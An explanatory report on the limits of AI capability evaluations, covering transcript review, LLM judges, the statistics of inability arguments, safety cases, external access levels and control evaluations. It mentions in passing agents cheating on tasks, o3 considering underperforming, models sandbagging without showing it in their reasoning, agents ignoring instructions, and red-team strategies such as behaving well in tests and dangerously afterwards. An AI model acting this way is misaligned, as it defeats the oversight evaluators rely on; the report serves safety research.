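A transcript is a record of what an agent read, wrote and did during a test, sometimes including its reasoning. People found many of the errors described above only by reading the transcripts. A score can't show that an agent copied an answer from a website or lacked a piece of software.

Transcripts also help evaluators decide whether a problem affected the score. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first checking how often it occurs in successful and unsuccessful attempts. If agents cheat only on tasks they still fail, the cheating hasn't inflated the score, though it may be a serious finding about their behaviour. In one instance, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so the idea didn't change its answer.

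People can't read millions of words per test, so evaluators use language models as judges. Kirgis and colleagues checked two of these judges against their own list of 25 faulty τ-Bench tasks. Both judges found nearly all of the 25 but also flagged many other tasks.

| Judge | Tasks flagged | Matching the 25 | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 1 |

Deleting every task that GPT-5 flagged would have removed 12 that people considered sound. These judges are useful for choosing what a person should read, but not for correcting a score automatically.

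The judge that Wang and colleagues used to spot leaked answers made the opposite kind of mistake. On one benchmark, everything it flagged was a real leak, but it found only 83.3% of the leaks. At that rate, an evaluator who finds ten leaks should expect to have missed about two. The rate is uncertain because it comes from only about a dozen leaks.

Some scoring errors can't be detected from a transcript. A model can reproduce an answer memorised in training without saying so, which looks like skill, and a model that underperforms on purpose may never mention it in its reasoning. Developers also restrict what outsiders can see. For commercial research agents, Wang and colleagues could get only the final answer, a summary and a list of the pages visited. They want companies to release the full search record. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers worried about trade secrets or privacy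 could give independent evaluators controlled access to transcripts.

### Can an accurate score measure the wrong ability?

Even an error-free test eventually saturates. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. As scores approach the maximum, differences between models shrink, and a few faulty items can determine which model ranks first. A test with faulty items can saturate well below 100%, as may have happened with SWE-bench Verified.

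A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a threshold, but it can't show by how much. To measure that, evaluators need harder tasks, which are also harder to grade. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts in various occupations write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI says this approach takes a lot of resources but is increasingly necessary.

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Coding benchmarks are supposed to measure whether a model can do a software developer's work, but they usually check only whether the code runs correctly. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which the software projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests, often because the code was hard to read or didn't follow the project's standards. By that estimate, a model that passes 80% of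 the problems would produce acceptable work on about 40%.

τ-Bench has a similar problem even without its faulty tasks. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores on the sound tasks. But on 13 tasks in which the simulated customer pushed for something the policy forbids, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline choosing between them on the basis of the main score would have missed this.

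The gap matters especially for AI research, where developers use test results to decide whether a model could speed up the creation of more dangerous ones. In the two projects that ended in rejected papers, a coding benchmark would have measured the agents' engineering accurately but missed their poor research judgement. Kirgis and colleagues also report that the agents ignored explicit instructions, including a limit on paper length, a simpler failing that the benchmark would also have missed.

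## Can failing a test show that a system is not dangerous?

When OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra was not Critical in biology, it relied on tests whose thresholds Astra had missed. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. In its simplest form it has three premises:

1. Causing the harm requires a certain ability.
2. If the model had that ability, the test would reveal it.
3. The model failed the test.

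If all three are true, the model can't cause the harm. The third is usually the easiest to check, so most disputes are about the first two.

*Safety Cases* (2024) sets a more demanding standard for using failed tests to show that a model is not dangerous. The model must still fail after evaluators train it on the test tasks, and it must remain incapable as people modify it after release. The red team must also be about as good at finding ways to cause harm as real users would be. Otherwise, evaluators might test carefully for one attack and miss another that someone uses.

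### What does a failure prove?

When a model fails a test, the result shows only that it didn't succeed with the prompts, tools and budget it had. A genuine success gives what Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call a lower bound in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, meaning that the model has at least the ability it used.

Their main example is a test of exploiting buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write data outside the memory reserved for it. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of them. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. An evaluator who saw only the first result could have concluded that the model was almost harmless in this respect.

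Medical researchers have a similar problem when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. For an AI test, the equivalent questions are how well evaluators elicited the ability and how many runs they made.

### How many failures are enough?

If a model succeeds with probability p in each independent run, it fails all n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

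p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 26%. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten attempts about one time in twenty. For more than about 30 runs with no successes, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs, so 300 failures give a bound of about 1%.

These bounds apply to a single attempt. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, and the repeated-attempts formula gives the chance of at least one.

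| Runs, all failed | Upper bound on success rate | Chance of success in 10 attempts at that rate | Chance in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To show with 95% confidence that an attacker making k attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, evaluators need about 58 × k test runs, all unsuccessful. For 100 attempts, that is about 5,800 runs. If the first failed attack would alert the defenders and end the attempt, 59 runs would be enough.

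Many safety tests have far fewer tasks than this. Astra, for example, solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. If those seven were a random sample of similar challenges, the result would be compatible with Astra solving up to 35% of all such challenges.

The gap between testing and use is even larger for a popular model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluators typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n queries is

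1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each query had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a test with 1,000 queries would find no harmful answers 99.9% of the time. A million queries would have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harmful answers should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers at a certain rate or at half that rate, and then sees none in 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the probability of the higher one falls from 50% to about 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%. This drop is small partly because the two rates are so close, but even if the alternative to 0.1% were zero, the probability would fall only to 37%. The same test result is therefore much weaker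 evidence against rare failures than against common ones. Kaur compared eight test suites with this standard and found them several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic harms.

A better test can provide more evidence than a larger one. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a testing campaign gets harmful results from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign finds nothing, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to 10%. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence, if dangerous models gave harmful results on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%.

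More runs also can't make up for poor elicitation. Thousands of extra runs with GPT-4 Turbo's original set-up would have made the 5% estimate more precise, but wouldn't have shown that the model could reach 71% with a different set-up.

### Testing an easier step

Evaluators can strengthen a negative result by testing a much easier skill that the dangerous task requires. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls this an indirect inability argument. For example, instead of running a realistic test of manipulation, which needs human participants, evaluators could try to show that the model is bad at planning, at understanding its own situation or at working out what other people believe.

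An attack can't succeed more often than a step it depends on. Suppose a cyberattack requires moving from one machine to another, and a model fails at this in all 300 runs. The 1% bound then also applies to the whole attack. If the rest of the attack would succeed at most a tenth of the time after that step, the bound for the whole attack is 0.1%. Evaluators would have needed about 3,000 failed runs of the full attack to show this directly.

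An easier task also gives evaluators a larger margin for error when a model fails it. Better prompting might turn a narrow failure into a success, but it is less likely to do so when the model failed despite a lot of help. Code World Model's failure to break into Meta's practice machines is convincing partly because Meta gave it so much help. Passing an easy task proves little about danger, since many harmless models could pass it too, so evaluators then have to move on to a harder one.

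*Safety case template for frontier AI* applies similar reasoning to the choice of threat models. Developers using the template start with the least sophisticated abilities that could cause harm, such as helping someone without technical skills to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. A model that can't help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. There may be exceptions, since a model whose advice is useless to a novice could still save an expert time.

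The argument fails if an attacker can get around the missing ability. A model that can't find software flaws might still exploit one that the user supplies or that it looks up online. *Safety case template* also recommends testing automated agents separately, because a skilled attacker could achieve more by building an agent than by chatting with the model. Some attack methods are secret for national security reasons, so evaluators may not know every route an attacker could take. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails at several component skills might learn what it lacks from material in its prompt. For each plausible route, evaluators need either another test that the model fails or a reason to think the route depends on the same missing ability.

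### Working back from a year of use

In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, David Duvenaud describes how his team at Anthropic struggled to base a safety claim on failed tasks. It is easy to invent a task that would be frightening for a model to pass, such as guessing someone's password by looking at them. But failing it is very little evidence that the model is safe, because a dangerous human hacker would fail too.

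The difficulty of a task can also depend heavily on its set-up. Misleading someone may be trivial if they are a novice who doesn't care about the answer and almost impossible if they are an expert, and the team didn't know which was closer to a real attack. They tried thresholds that combined levels of hacking, planning and social engineering (tricking people into giving access), but couldn't defend them.

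They proposed instead to measure how often a model succeeds in short interactions, extend the results to the hundreds of thousands of interactions in a year of use, and work backwards to a maximum acceptable success rate. Suppose a company expects 200,000 interactions in which a model could sabotage its work, and will accept a 1% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. The success rate per interaction then has to be below about one in 20 million. Showing that directly would take about 60 million runs without a success.

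Companies couldn't do this for realistic tasks, so they would also have to rely on catching sabotage attempts. Duvenaud's team therefore included an overseer in some tests to look for suspicious behaviour. He acknowledges that the results don't settle where the threshold should be. But to do the calculation, a company has to state how much use it expects and how much risk it will accept, which it doesn't have to do when it only lists failed tasks.

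### Are these limits fundamental?

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that, with current methods, more thorough testing can't overcome the main limits of evaluations. Evaluators have no principled way to know whether they have brought out a model's full ability.

They think the problem is easier to manage for misuse, because evaluators only have to be better than attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities. Evaluators may have an advantage if they can fine-tune the model or use a version without refusals, but they lose much of it if someone steals or publishes the model's weights.

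A misaligned system acting by itself is a harder case, since it might use abilities that no human managed to elicit, or deliberately underperform in the test. Fine-tuning may bring out a hidden ability if people can supply examples of good performance, but they can't do that for an attack nobody has thought of.

Failure at a prerequisite task can be good evidence about a current model, but Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that it gives much warning about the next one. Developers hope that an easier "precursor" ability will appear well before the dangerous one and give them time to prepare. But one advance, such as a better way of eliciting abilities, could bring both at once.

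After meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 researchers, developers and officials from 13 countries concluded that tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that a system may be capable of worse behaviour than any that testers find.

As Barnett and Thiergart argue, a failed test can't establish with certainty the upper limit of a model's abilities. But it can provide strong evidence, which they deny. The further the model falls short, the stronger the evidence. If a small chatbot can't write a working ten-line program even after evaluators have fine-tuned it and given it tools, it is very unlikely that an attacker could use it to break into a power station.

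The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* takes this position, treating the argument as good for systems with low enough capabilities but saying that confidence should decrease as results approach a danger threshold. A new scaffold made GPT-4 Turbo about 14 times as successful, which gives some idea of how far below the threshold results need to be.

Evaluators can sometimes establish that a specialised system lacks an ability without testing it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that an inability argument could in theory rest on an understanding of the system. A conventional chess engine outputs only chess moves and evaluations of positions, so it can't write malicious code. The protein model ESM3 can't write malicious code either, but it might still be able to design toxins, because some toxins are proteins. Evaluators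 can therefore rule out many harms from the kind of output a specialised system produces, and concentrate on testing it within its own domain. They need to reassess the system if someone connects it to a language model.

### What can outside evaluators conclude?

When a model fails an outside evaluator's test, the result is weaker evidence that the model is not dangerous if the evaluator had little access to it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

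| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | What outsiders can conclude if they find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Asking questions, including with refusals and filters removed, and reading the model's reasoning | Outlines of the training data and internal test results | The model probably has no obvious dangerous ability |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on their own data, and seeing the probability of each output token | Detailed testing methods | The ability did not appear even after targeted training |
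| AL3 | Inspecting and changing the model's internal activity, and full control over fine-tuning | Full test reports and a breakdown of the training data | A hidden ability is less likely, and the developer's own claims stand up to checking |

At AL2, evaluators can use token probabilities to calculate the chance of a particular short answer directly, without waiting for it to appear among thousands of samples. This is less useful for a long cyberattack, where success depends on many actions and on how the target responds.

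Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and longer for AL3, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. In January 2026 the researchers thought AL2 was clearly feasible for frontier companies, but said outsiders had not yet tried AL3's deeper model access on a closed model. More access increases the risk that trade secrets or dangerous information will leak, though developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers.

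Even AL3 leaves the first premise of the inability argument largely untested. Inspecting a model's internal activity can help show whether it has an ability, but not whether an attacker needs that ability.

### From inability to safeguards

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would at first argue that their models lacked dangerous abilities. Once models crossed the thresholds for those abilities, developers would have to argue that nobody would use them to cause unacceptable harm. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

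He was largely right about the lower danger levels. Later that year, Anthropic could no longer make the argument for Claude Opus 4, and by September 2026 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was making it for its leading models at the lower danger level for biological weapons.

OpenAI and Anthropic still use inability arguments at the higher biological risk levels. OpenAI maintains that Astra is below the Critical level in biology, and Anthropic maintains that Opus 5.5 has not reached CB-2. These claims deserve less confidence than similar claims about much weaker models. Astra missed its threshold on the virus-shell task by far less than the gap that better scaffolding closed for GPT-4 Turbo.

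Below those higher levels, the case for release now depends on safeguards. Lawrence Chan of METR told *Transformer* that the new claim is that an AI can't do dangerous things while its developers are watching it very closely. Developers can test this with control evaluations, which assume that the model is trying to defeat its safeguards. A red team devises strategies for the model, such as behaving well during tests and dangerously afterwards, and evaluators check whether it can carry them out.

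Safeguards don't remove the need for inability arguments. The AI Security Institute points out that a developer relying on safeguards against misuse still has to show that the system can't intentionally cause harm. Tests of safeguards have the same statistical limits. If a red team fails to get past a filter in 300 independent attempts, similar attempts could still succeed about 1% of the time.

Safeguards are a much weaker basis for releasing a model that anyone can download, because users can remove them. The developer has to argue either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or, as Meta did, that it adds little to existing risk. The developer also can't effectively withdraw the model if that judgement is wrong, so an argument that the model lacks the ability has to allow for tools and scaffolds that people build long after the tests.
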